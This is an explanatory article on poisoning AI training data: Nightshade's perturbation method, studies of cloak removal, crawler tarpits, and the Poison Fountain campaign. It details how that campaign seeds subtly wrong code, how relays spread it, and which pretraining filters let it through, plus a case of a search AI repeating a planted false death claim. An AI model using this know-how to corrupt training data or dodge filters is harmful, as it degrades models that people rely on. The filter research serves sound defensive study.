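The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions that call them dogs. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, found that 500 to 1,000 such pictures could corrupt a concept, but a filter that compares pictures with their captions catches most of them. Nightshade instead starts with a real picture of a dog and a correct caption, and changes the picture so that a model reads it as a cat. It looks for the change δ that achieves

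minimum of D(F(x + δ), F(a)), with the size of δ below a limit b.

Here x is the dog picture and a is a typical picture of a cat, which the software generates with an image model. F turns a picture into the list of numbers a model uses to represent its contents, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. The software changes the dog picture so that its numbers come as close as possible to the cat's, while the limit b keeps the change too small for people to notice. A model that trains on the result learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

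This takes few pictures because even a training set of hundreds of millions of images contains relatively few of any one thing. Ordinary pictures of dogs also vary, so they pull the model in different directions, while Nightshade's pictures all pull it the same way. In tests on Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version of a popular image generator, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one prompt. With 100, about 85 percent of the images made for the poisoned word showed something else, and with 200, 96 percent did. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled the results for related words such as "puppy" and "husky".

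Shan and colleagues got the figure of 100 by updating a finished Stable Diffusion XL model with 100,000 new images plus the poisoned ones, rather than training it from the beginning. In a smaller model that they did train from the beginning, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean ones, and was about 2 percent of the clean pictures related to the concept. The big models they tested had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pictures. If the 2 percent rule holds at that scale, corrupting one word in a new model would take about 20,000 poisoned pictures in its training set. An attacker would have to post more than that, since crawlers would miss some.

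Nightshade can also degrade a whole model. When the team poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the model produced poor images for all prompts, including those nobody had attacked. By the usual measures of quality, it was worse than an image generator from 2017. The attack took 25,000 poisoned pictures, about a fifth of all the images in the update, and a group of artists would struggle to get anywhere near that share of a commercial company's data.

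Artists were still very interested. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and the University of Cambridge put the total for both tools at almost nine million by June 2025. Reddit users also discuss cloaking much more often than text poisoning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 564 posts about image cloaking in communities devoted to arguing about AI, and 151 data-poisoning actions across all the communities it studied.

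### How well the cloaks held up

Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They took 18 protected pictures by each of 10 artists, cleaned them with ordinary techniques such as enlarging, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. They also trained models on the same artists' unprotected work. Paid participants then compared the two sets of imitations, without being told which was which, and judged which looked better and which was closer to the artist's style.

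People would prefer the imitation made from protected art half the time if protection made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly. With the best cleaning method, the median rate was above 40 percent for each of the three tools, so very little protection was left. Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning program, slightly different from the one Glaze's creators had used, people preferred the imitation made from protected art 30 percent of the time, while Glaze's original results implied 10 percent at most.

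The judges were not artists. Most artists had declined to take part in a study that might reflect badly on the tools they used. This matters less than it might seem, because most of the customers an artist could lose are not artists either.

Hönig and colleagues also make a more general argument, which I think is the strongest part of the paper.

Artists have to cloak a picture before posting it, and anyone can then save it and wait for a better way to remove the cloak. The Chicago team released Glaze 2.1 in response to the study, and the University of Chicago's *Glaze* page now offers version 2.2, but neither version can strengthen the cloak on copies that people have already saved.

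That study did not test Nightshade. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a program that learns from public examples what the alterations look like and then subtracts them. The program recognized Nightshade pictures with 99.98 percent accuracy. In Nightshade's original tests, the filters had missed more than half of the altered pictures.

The removal tools also weaken a fallback argument for Nightshade. Its creators had pointed out that even a developer who could detect the altered pictures would probably throw them away, which would keep them out of the training set as the artist wanted. But a developer who can restore the pictures has no need to do that.

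By 2026, removing a cloak no longer took a specialized program. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary image-editing models could strip six kinds of protection, and that they did so better than specialized tools in the cases where the two could be compared. Newer and larger models removed protection more effectively, so the problem will probably get worse. Cloaking may still stop a careless copier, but an artist shouldn't rely on it against anyone who makes an effort.

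### Why site owners stopped relying on robots.txt

Website owners complained that crawlers were using up their server capacity as well as taking their text. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* reports that Anthropic's crawler visited the repair site iFixit more than a million times in a day. Gergely Nagy, a software developer, said in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth.

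Site owners have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Each entry names a crawler, or all crawlers, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. AI companies are free to ignore the file. They also use many crawlers and often rename them, so an owner may not know which names to list.

A site can instead refuse to answer a crawler. More than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild*. But Cloudflare explains in *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) that blocking a crawler alerts its operator that it has been spotted, and the operator can then disguise it and try again.

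### Nepenthes, Iocaine and AI Labyrinth

A crawler tarpit lets the crawler in and wastes its time. In January 2025, a programmer calling himself Aaron B. released a tarpit called Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous plant. Every link on a Nepenthes page leads to another page that the program generates on the spot, so a crawler that follows links never runs out of them. The program also deliberately makes the pages load very slowly.

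Aaron B. acknowledged to 404 Media that trapping a crawler affects only a small part of a company's operation, because its other crawlers keep collecting elsewhere. When someone who claimed to run an AI company said such traps were easy to avoid, Aaron B. cited millions of lines in the server's logs as evidence that they were not, even for Google.

Nagy liked Nepenthes and built his own version, Iocaine, named after the undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*. It relies on a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request to a site, to send ordinary visitors to the real pages and suspected crawlers to generated nonsense. Iocaine 1.0.0 was not designed to slow crawlers down because, according to LinuxLinks, Nagy had noticed that they behaved slightly better when they kept receiving plausible pages. They disguised themselves less and visited at a steadier pace. Producing the nonsense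 takes a server hardly more work than sending an ordinary file.

Iocaine can be a practical way to protect a server, although Nagy told Open Source Security (2026) that he was also on a crusade to make crawler operators' lives "a living hell". The program has since grown from a tarpit into a broader defense against scrapers. As a last resort, Iocaine 3.5.1 can make a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before letting it in.

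Cloudflare brought the idea to ordinary businesses in March 2025 with AI Labyrinth, which any customer, free or paying, can switch on. For suspected scrapers only, it adds links that people can't see, leading to pages that an AI model wrote in advance. Cloudflare reasons that no human would go four links deep, so it records any visitor that does and uses that record to recognize the same crawler on other sites.

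Cloudflare filled the maze with real scientific facts because it did not want to add misinformation to the internet. A model trained on those pages would learn nothing false. Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth* documentation, updated in August 2026, says that crawlers that respect no-crawl instructions are unaffected. Other traps are designed with much less care. Miasma, for instance, passes on Poison Fountain's flawed output.

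### A billion requests to a fake company

In July 2026, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, presented an experiment on how much crawlers will take if nobody stops them. Silvers set up a website for a company that doesn't exist, with a valid robots.txt file and tens of billions of possible pages, and did not block or slow any crawler. It answered a billion requests in five months, an average of about 75 a second. These were some of the busiest crawlers:

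| Crawler | Total requests | Requests for robots.txt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta's ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |

The last column doesn't show that any crawler broke a rule, because the presentation doesn't say whether the robots.txt file told these crawlers to stay away. A company can also fetch the file with one crawler and share its contents with another. OpenAI's search crawler requested it 194,888 times, which may be why GPTBot hardly ever did.

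More damagingly, Silvers found that the traffic attributed to Alibaba was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from a Google search. Robots.txt entries and blocks based on a crawler's name are useless against such traffic.

The experiment also suggests that a single trap puts little burden on the industry. In March 2025, Cloudflare counted more than 50 billion AI crawler requests a day on its network. At that rate, the fake company's five-month total equals about half an hour of crawling. Meanwhile, Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the trap's own server at one point, and Silvers depended on donated computers and network capacity.

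### Silverer, a poisoning tool with police backing

Data poisoning also has uses beyond opposing AI companies. Monash University, whose staff wrote April's article on civil disobedience, is developing a cloaking tool called Silverer with the Australian Federal Police. It targets criminals who use AI to make child abuse material and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people.

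People would run their photographs through Silverer before posting them. According to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, Silverer adds a subtle pattern to each picture, and a model fine-tuned on the pictures learns to reproduce the pattern instead of the person. Offenders often have only a handful of photographs of a victim, so altering those few could make a difference. Silverer's funding comes from assets that the police have confiscated.

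Silverer was still a prototype when the police announced it, in or after October 2025. They called early results promising but gave no figures. Commander Rob Nelson compared the tool to speed bumps on an illegal drag racing strip and said that ways around such methods tend to appear quickly. Ways around Glaze did appear quickly. Nelson still urged the public to consider poisoning pictures that criminals might misuse, so at least one police force regards data poisoning as legitimate self-defense.

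### Whom each tool affects

Police support for Silverer doesn't imply support for every kind of poisoning, because the tools affect different people. Glaze and Silverer protect someone's own pictures, and they damage only the models of people who try to copy an artist or fake a photograph. Crawler traps make scraping more expensive for the company that does it, but they can also contaminate training data. Nepenthes is also meant for people who "just want to see these AI models burn", according to its website, and some tarpit text has reached a public training dataset.

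Nightshade is meant to damage the model, so it affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never took anything from an artist. Shan and colleagues defend it as a deterrent, arguing that developers who respect artists' wishes and leave their pictures alone have nothing to fear. Poison Fountain also tries to damage the model, but with flawed code that its makers produce for crawlers to take, not with work that anyone treasures.

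## How Poison Fountain produces and spreads flawed code

Poison Fountain reportedly launched in either December 2025 or early January 2026. The two dates could both be right if the service ran for a few weeks before its founders promoted it. The Register covered it on January 11, and Hacker News readers were discussing it the same day.

### What the founders wanted, and who they claimed to be

In their statement of purpose, the founders went beyond Geoffrey Hinton's warning and said they wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They asked visitors to "assist the war effort" by storing and passing on the flawed material. A member of the group told The Register that regulation would not be enough because the technology had already spread around the world and nobody could stop it. "What's left is weapons," said the member, whom Futurism also quoted.

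If nobody can stop the technology, poisoning can't stop it either, and can at most buy time. In the January Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain*, a reader called bmacho defended the campaign as a way to do that. Another, fathermarz, expected the companies to carry on with less stable and less safe models. That outcome should worry anyone who fears extinction, since they would presumably want the models to be reliable. HotGarbage welcomed the prospect of less reliable models, hoping that people would stop trusting what the models write.

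Poison Fountain's aim also differs from Nightshade's. Nightshade's creators say it won't harm developers who leave artists' pictures alone. Poison Fountain's founders object to machine intelligence itself, so a company that bought all its training data would still be a target. In the thread, samrus saw Poison Fountain as a deterrent like Nightshade, aimed at companies that don't pay for data, but the founders' statement doesn't mention payment.

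The founders claimed to work in the AI industry. The Register's source said that five people were taking part, some of them employees of major American AI companies, but The Register could not verify this. SpicyLemonZest quoted that caveat in *Poison Fountain* and complained that The Register's headline had still called the participants industry insiders. Futurism repeated the claim without the caveat.

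All the public evidence for the claim comes from people who say they belong to the group. It could still be true, because an employee who sabotaged an employer's products would have good reason to stay anonymous. But the service doesn't require inside knowledge. The idea came from published research, including the experiment with 250 documents, and any experienced web developer could build the rest.

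Some Hacker News readers accepted the claim but were suspicious of the founders' motive. They speculated that the founders might hold shares in companies that had already collected clean data, in which case poisoning the web would mainly hurt newer competitors and open-source projects. No evidence supports this theory, but poisoning could plausibly have that effect whatever the founders intended.

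### A new page for every request

Poison Fountain generates something different each time, according to tintor in the *Poison Fountain* thread. tintor gave this as the reason that sigmar's suggestion, to copy the publicly available bad data and delete anything that matches it, wouldn't work.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* largely confirms this, based on 2,000 responses collected from the live service in August 2026, 98 percent of which were unique. About half were code in various programming languages and half were text. In a sample of 50 texts, 41 resembled technical documentation and seven resembled news stories. The code had a median length of 130 lines, compared with 66 in The Stack, a public collection of real source code.

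About two-thirds of the documents the researchers checked by hand had at least one error. One sports report described a game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist, and a piece of technical advice referred to a nonexistent version of the Python programming language, 3.20. Each confirmed error appeared only once in the 2,000 documents. The material that did recur, such as license notices and the names of real functions, was correct, and the researchers concluded that the service reuses it from its sources. The service therefore probably starts with real documents and introduces errors into them.

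Because the material keeps changing, it is hard to recognize, but it may also be less harmful. Nightshade's altered pictures of dogs all push a model toward the same wrong answer, while Poison Fountain's errors push it toward thousands of different ones, and its training data will also include correct versions of many of them. In the January thread, sigmar asked how constantly changing material could achieve any specific, measurable effect, since the research behind the campaign had repeated one fixed trigger. Nobody in the thread gave a good answer. The founders might reply that they want general degradation rather than a specific effect, but that makes success harder to measure.

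Because Poison Fountain is a public service, its opponents can also collect samples of its output. In the April discussion that speckx started, vidarh argued that anyone with access to a method of poisoning can use it to train a detector. Others thought this was too simple. For example, kibwen pointed out that a company might not bother to build a detector if the poisoned subject had little commercial value. That helps people who want to poison data about an obscure hobby, but it doesn't help Poison Fountain much, because code is one of the subjects AI companies care about most.

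### A worked example: Earth's radius

SpicyLemonZest posted a sample in *Poison Fountain* to show how hard the errors are to spot. The sample is a Python function that calculates how big Earth looks from a satellite.

The correct calculation needs only a right triangle. Let *R* be Earth's radius and *h* the satellite's altitude, so that the satellite is *R* + *h* from Earth's center. A line from the satellite to the horizon just touches the surface, where it meets Earth's radius at a right angle. Half the angle that Earth fills in the satellite's view, θ, is therefore

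θ = arcsin(*R* / (*R* + *h*)).

The sample gives *R* as 7,381 km, although the real figure is 6,371 km. It also calculates *R* − *h* where it should calculate *R* + *h*. The results for its altitude of 552 km are:

| Version of the function | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | arcsin(6371 / 6923) | 67.0° |
| With both errors | arcsin(7381 / 6829) = arcsin(1.08) | No answer |
| With the subtraction fixed but not the radius | arcsin(7381 / 7933) | 68.5° |

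No angle has a sine greater than 1, so Python stops with an error when it reaches arcsin(1.08). The subtraction makes the fraction too large at any realistic altitude, so the first test anybody ran would catch the mistake.

The wrong radius is more dangerous because a programmer who fixed the subtraction would get 68.5 degrees, which looks reasonable. A comment beside the number 7,381 also labels it as Earth's mean radius. A reader who didn't know the true figure could easily miss the mistake, and so could a test that only checked whether the function returned an angle. A test would have to compare the result with an independent calculation to catch it.

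An error of a degree and a half can matter because the function comes from a section of code about view factors, which engineers use to work out how much heat one object receives from another. For a small plate facing Earth, the view factor is the square of *R* / (*R* + *h*), so the wrong radius would make it about 2 percent too high.

The comments contain errors as well. One has a remainder sign (%) in the formula instead of a division sign. Another gives arcsin(6470/6920) as 67.4 degrees, but the correct value is 69.2, and the fraction should have been 6371/6921. No test would catch these errors, because a computer ignores comments when it runs a program. A language model in pretraining doesn't run the code, and it learns from the comments as it does from the rest of the page.

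Several of the errors are single-character swaps, such as a minus sign for a plus sign, or "half+angle" for "half-angle". A simple program could make changes like these to working code. This seems to conflict with tintor's statement that another language model generates the material, though the service may use both methods or may have changed since January.

Some of the code collected in August had subtler flaws. In one example from *Anti-AI in the Wild*, two branches of a function were swapped, so it stored a blank whenever there was real information to save. Every command in it was legitimate, and unlike the satellite function, it could run for some time before anyone noticed the missing data.

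DonHopkins replied to SpicyLemonZest's sample with a list of its faults, including the wrong constants and the reversed operations. But DonHopkins knew there were faults to find, while a programmer skimming code that looks competent has no such warning.

### How volunteers' websites pass it on

The flawed material comes from the developer's own server, and volunteers relay it through their own websites. This makes it harder for AI companies to avoid than if their crawlers only had to skip a single address.

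A volunteer puts links in the code of ordinary web pages, where crawlers find them but human visitors don't see them. When a crawler follows one, the volunteer's server requests new material from Poison Fountain and sends it to the crawler as though it were another page of the site. The crawler may then store the material under the volunteer's address, alongside real articles, so blocking Poison Fountain's own address would not remove that copy.

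Miasma, which the programmer Austin Weeks released in March 2026, combines this with a crawler tarpit. Each page it sends contains flawed material from Poison Fountain and several links to more Miasma pages. Weeks suggests releasing each crawler after about 100,000 pages to limit the cost to the site owner. Screen readers skip the links that lead into the trap, so blind visitors should not end up there. A later version, 0.4.2, still uses Poison Fountain's output.

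*Discourse Poison Fountain* does a similar job for sites that run Discourse, a popular forum program. It adds links to poisoned pages, but only for visitors who haven't logged in. It also stores the flawed material for a while and reuses it, which reduces the load on Poison Fountain's server. However, the same text can then appear at many addresses on one forum, and deduplication would remove most of the copies.

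Neither add-on comes from Poison Fountain's developer, and both creators warn users that they are passing on material they don't control. A Hacker News commenter, hamburglar, had pointed out in January that a site that automatically relays whatever another server sends could end up hosting something much worse than bad code. To reduce this risk, Miasma by default stops a visitor's browser from running any program hidden in the material, and the Discourse plugin can refuse anything except text. These measures protect visitors from malicious software but don't check what the text contains. Weeks also disclaims responsibility for any retaliation by the companies whose crawlers Miasma traps.

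Poison Fountain's founders set out to damage machine intelligence in general, but the add-ons are more restrained. By default, the Discourse plugin uses the site's robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away from the poisoned pages, and Weeks advises Miasma's users to do the same. A crawler that follows these instructions never receives the poison. This is close to the bargain that Nightshade's creators offer, but it also means the add-ons can't reach a model whose developer gathers data only with crawlers that comply.

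*Anti-AI in the Wild* found that Poison Fountain's own server answers every request with flawed generated material, even a request for robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers.

Another weakness of relays is that they put code on web pages, while developers often take training code from repositories, the online folders where programmers store and share projects. Slopinator, a third add-on, is meant to address this by packaging poisoned code as repositories and uploading them to GitHub, the largest site of that kind. Only two posts in the researchers' collection mentioned it, so it doesn't seem to have caught on among Reddit users.

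### A forum that depends on one developer

In February 2026, the developer created r/PoisonFountain to announce the service and help people connect their websites to it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* counts 306 threads in the forum's first few months, up to June 15. The developer wrote about 156 of the 291 posts whose author is known (53.6 percent), or more than one a day.

Other people were more active in the comments, where they wrote about 2,450 of the 3,182 (77.1 percent). So the forum had an audience, but it mostly reacted to the developer's posts. In 39.5 percent of the threads, someone claimed that the poison worked, and in 16.3 percent, someone expressed doubt. These figures don't show whether the poison works, because supporters of a campaign are likely to gather in its forum and few of them could test a commercial model's training.

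From February to June, the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator, or roughly one every two weeks. Volunteers didn't have to do anything to get them, because their websites request fresh material from the central server each time. If a company learned to recognize one version, the developer could change the output of nearly every relay at once. But the relays would soon have nothing new to send if the developer lost interest or the server went offline. A copy of the service on Tor, a network that hides where a server is, offers some protection against a shutdown.

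Poison Fountain is also a small part of online resistance to AI. The researchers searched 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit forums and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a specific action against AI. Of these, 151 (4.6 percent) involved data poisoning, and 59 of those came from r/PoisonFountain.

The 4.6 percent figure depends on what the researchers counted. Their search found nearly every post about a named cloaking tool or tarpit but missed most actions that involved no tool, such as opting out of training, so a complete count would probably lower data poisoning's share. The share would be higher if they had not classed most posts about Nightshade as image cloaking. Nightshade is designed to poison models, and it had 465 mentions, against 64 for Poison Fountain. The total also includes general AI forums, where many of the "actions" were attempts to detect AI-written schoolwork.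 In the 21 forums devoted to supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, data poisoning made up about 7.5 percent of actions.

A different Reddit forum, r/poisonai, has had more visible success. Its members invent false claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) reported in June that the search engine's AI-generated results had falsely said the president died of rabies, and attributed the error partly to the forum and partly to the AI mixing up its sources. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the forum "r/poison" and reports that it had 46,000 followers in August.

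The rabies story worked through retrieval, and pranksters can check whether a search tool has picked up their claim by asking it. People who relay Poison Fountain's output have to wait for a company to collect it, train a model on it and release the model. Even then, they have no easy way to tell whether they contributed to a bug in code the model writes.

### The goal of a terabyte a day

By April, the forum's goal was to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. A terabyte of plain English text is about 250 billion tokens. At that rate, it would take about 45 days to match the 11.2 trillion tokens used for SmolLM3, the small model mentioned earlier.

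In Miasma's documentation, Weeks estimates that 100,000 compressed pages come to around 250 megabytes. At that size, a terabyte a day would be about 400 million pages, enough to fill 4,000 crawlers to the limit Weeks suggests. The fake company in Silvers's experiment answered about 6.5 million requests a day, so the campaign would need roughly 60 sites as busy as that one. Crawlers make enough requests for this to be possible, since 400 million is less than 1 percent of the daily AI crawler requests that Cloudflare counted on its network in March 2025.

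Getting crawlers to direct those requests to poisoned pages is harder. Most volunteers run ordinary websites that can't support unlimited traffic. Weeks sensibly advises them to limit how quickly each crawler can fetch pages, to avoid overloading their servers, but this makes the target harder to reach.

It is unclear how close the campaign has come to a terabyte a day. Miasma can count the requests each crawler makes, but it keeps the count on the site owner's machine, so there is no public total. The best indirect evidence is in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, which examined 45 Reddit threads that discussed Poison Fountain and had comments. In about 12 of them, someone claimed to have used it. Some of those claims may be false, and other people may run relays without mentioning it on Reddit. Still, claims in a dozen threads suggest a much smaller network than a terabyte a day would require, unless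 a few of the volunteers have very busy sites.

Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of success. A relay that sent one stored page a million times would raise the total as much as one that sent a million different pages, and a crawler's operator might discard them all.

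## How much of the flawed data reaches training sets

A model can learn from a flawed page only if a crawler stores the page and the developer's curation keeps it. Hacker News readers disagreed about whether curation would remove such pages as soon as they heard of Poison Fountain. In the January thread *Poison Fountain*, mapontosevenths expected the usual filters to catch most of the material, because generated text would have odd word sequences or an abnormal reading level. The commenter thought the methods that weeded out machine-written spam 20 years ago would discard it, and that a lazier developer could ask a small language model whether each page made sense. Ifkaluva added that big AI companies spend heavily on choosing data and train models to predict whether a batch will help.

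Supporters relied on every page being different, so no list of known bad pages can be complete. One of them, functionmouse, compared AI companies to rats: "Any rat who rejects all poisons without error would surely starve." A filter strict enough to stop every flawed page would also throw away a lot of good ones.

Reddit users were split as well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 43 threads with testable claims about the output of poisoning tools and crawler tarpits. In 16, people expected filters to remove the output, and in 11 they asserted it would get through. No earlier study had measured what happens to the output of such tools.

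### How much of the output is wrong

The researchers first checked whether Poison Fountain's output is as flawed as its founders say. Three of them read the same 322 documents, 164 of code and 158 of text, and classified each by majority vote. They called a document defective if it used a programming command that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or had broken logic. They found 219 documents, or 68.0 percent, defective, with similar rates for code (66.5 percent) and text (69.6 percent).

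Not every defect would teach a model something false. "Broken logic" appeared in 62.7 percent of the text, but that category includes scrambled phrases such as "serves success, your not your comfort". False facts appeared in 41.8 percent. In the code, 57.9 percent of documents misused a real command, which is probably more harmful because the result looks like ordinary programming.

Almost a third of the documents had no defects, so they would be good training material for a model. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output. Human programmers make mistakes too, and without a matching audit of their code, there is no way to tell how much worse the service's code is than the code models already learn from.

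The study also tested something close to the lazy solution by giving six language models the same instructions as the human readers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the people. GPT-5.4-mini flagged nearly the right share of documents, 64.6 percent, but often the wrong ones. Four of the six models date from 2025, so a newer one might do better. An imperfect filter can also still be useful, and the best of the six agreed with the human verdict on 80 percent of documents.

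### What Common Crawl stored

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers store, so the researchers searched Common Crawl, which makes its stored pages public. They collected 173 possible addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight that users had disclosed as public sources of generated pages. They downloaded everything Common Crawl had stored from those eight addresses in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, and checked that the pages contained a tool's output.

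| Source | Pages stored | Distinct documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain's own server | 14 | 14 |
| The Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |

Poison Fountain's 14 documents are very few for a campaign that aims to serve a terabyte a day. One likely reason is that its server sends plain text, which gives a crawler little to follow, whereas every Nepenthes page links to more Nepenthes pages. The blogger's tarpit reused a small pool of pages, and Common Crawl stored one of them under 13 addresses. Deduplication would therefore remove most of the tarpit's contribution.

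The reasons varied for the five sites with nothing stored. One blocked AI crawlers, and another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive saved them without their content. Common Crawl had no record of a third, an independent Poison Fountain relay. All the output in the table came from sites run by the tools' own developers, so there is no direct evidence that volunteers have put any Poison Fountain material into the archive.

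Material from other relays may have entered the archive unnoticed, since one relay reveals little about the rest and most volunteers don't announce their addresses. But some relays are probably missing from the archive, because *Discourse Poison Fountain* asks crawlers to stay away by default. Supporters were right that nobody can find the poison by matching known examples, because its distinctive errors don't recur. A program that looked for invented names in code didn't help either, because it flagged 61.5 percent of genuine names as fake.

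The largest source, which the table omits, is a pair of sites run by the developer of Iocaine. Common Crawl stored 4,353 distinct documents of tool output from them, nearly nine times as many as from Nepenthes. The researchers left these documents out of the main count because no Reddit post in their collection had disclosed the sites.

### What the filters check

The study rebuilt the filtering processes behind three public text collections (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline) and one for code, StarCoder2. The text filters have similar main steps but differ in the order of those steps and in strictness.

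A program first extracts the main text from a page and discards menus and other clutter. This step alone can keep a tarpit's pages out of training data. Iocaine's pages contain titles and links but no article, and FineWeb's extractor found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 pages tested.

The next step drops pages that aren't in English, but it doesn't check whether the English on the remaining pages makes sense. Only 28.1 percent of the raw Common Crawl pages in the study were in English, so this step removes far more ordinary pages than poisoned ones.

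The next step applies rules about word patterns, many of them first written for Gopher, an older language model. They measure things like word length, the number of symbols, repeated phrases and common words like "the". Text from Nepenthes almost always passes. Nepenthes uses a Markov chain, which chooses each word based on what followed the preceding words in a real text, so its nonsense has a normal mix of words. Poison Fountain's text often fails because one rule requires most words to contain a letter, and technical documentation is full of numbers and symbols. That rule accounted for 97.2 percent of the removals of Poison Fountain's text.

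Punctuation can matter just as much. C4 discards lines that don't end with a punctuation mark, and one of FineWeb's own quality filters is also sensitive to missing end punctuation. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the blogger's tarpit and filled it with meaningless text. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9 percent of the pages when each paragraph ended with a period, but only 16.4 percent without the periods.

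Another step removes duplicates and near-duplicates. This works well against a tarpit that recycles its pages, but hardly at all against Poison Fountain.

Some pipelines end by scoring pages with a classifier trained on examples of good and bad pages. Two of these classifiers rated Poison Fountain's text above real web text. The one behind FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that favors educational pages, gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for real FineWeb text. DCLM-baseline's classifier would have kept 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also approved 89.7 percent of Iocaine's output, though the earlier steps would already have removed all of it.

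These steps all measure how a page looks, which a computer can do for billions of pages with little computation, and none checks whether the page is true. Checking the facts would mean looking up each claim or running each program. A well-punctuated report on a baseball game played by the nonexistent Fort Worth Astros could therefore pass.

The test mapontosevenths had in mind would not have helped much against Poison Fountain either. One way to measure how unusual a text looks is perplexity:

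perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*),

where −log *p* is the penalty for each token that training tries to reduce. A perplexity of 31 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. Poison Fountain's text had a median of 31 and FineWeb's 42, so the poisoned text looked more normal than the real thing. Perplexity does expose Nepenthes. Once the researchers had removed the HTML tags, only about 1 percent of its pages passed. But the published pipelines they rebuilt don't use a perplexity filter.

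### How much text survived

The table shows how much of each kind of text passed all the steps. The raw Common Crawl row covers a sample of ordinary pages in every language.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
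| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb's filters removed a considerably larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary English web pages, while C4's removed about the same share of both. Of the raw web pages that passed the language check, 33.2 percent survived FineWeb and 46.8 percent survived C4. Poison Fountain survived both sets of filters more often than the web as a whole, mostly because its text is in English and most of the web isn't.

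FineWeb's filters removed most of Poison Fountain's text because of its format rather than its errors. About four-fifths of the text imitates technical documentation, and the filters kept only 1.6 percent of that part. They kept even less genuine documentation, 0.3 percent. Most of the poisoned text that survived must therefore have been in other formats, such as news stories. The developer could probably raise the survival rate a lot by generating more news and less documentation, without making the errors subtler.

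DCLM-baseline's 0.1 percent acceptance rate for poison is less of a success for the critics than it looks, because it accepted only 1.2 percent of the text that FineWeb's developers had already chosen. A filter that rejects nearly everything will reject nearly all the poison too. This is close to functionmouse's point about the rat, except that DCLM-baseline draws on so much of the web that it can reject most text and still have enough.

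The filters did not make the surviving text more accurate. FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 text documents that people had audited, and 23 of those 27 were defective. The defect rate was 69.6 percent before filtering and 85.2 percent after, but with so few documents the increase could be chance.

In the April discussion that speckx started, dspillett warned would-be poisoners that random words would be easy to filter out. Iocaine's results support this. The blogger's tarpit is the exception among the tarpits, with 69.1 percent of its archived pages passing FineWeb's filters and 63.6 percent passing C4's, because the pages happened to have the right format.

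### Why the code did so much better

Poison Fountain's code passed StarCoder2's filters 93.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for ordinary code from GitHub and 95.3 percent for code from The Stack, an already curated collection.

StarCoder2's filters remove near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with very long lines or too few letters and digits, and files that are mostly markup. Poison Fountain's code has few of these problems. In separate checks, 99.7 percent of it had valid syntax, and 3.0 percent of its documents referred to missing software packages, compared with 10.0 percent in The Stack. As with text, filtering barely changed the error rate. Before filtering, 66.5 percent of the code was defective, compared with 65.2 percent of the code that remained afterward.

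The 93.6 percent figure is the best result for Poison Fountain's supporters, but it depends on the large assumption that somebody would upload the code to public repositories. StarCoder2 takes files from code repositories, not web pages, and also selects them by license. Slopinator can upload the code, but there is little sign that many people use it. The relays that volunteers run put code on web pages, where text filters would normally process it instead. The study did not test the code against those filters, but rules that penalize symbols and require ordinary sentences would probably remove much of it.

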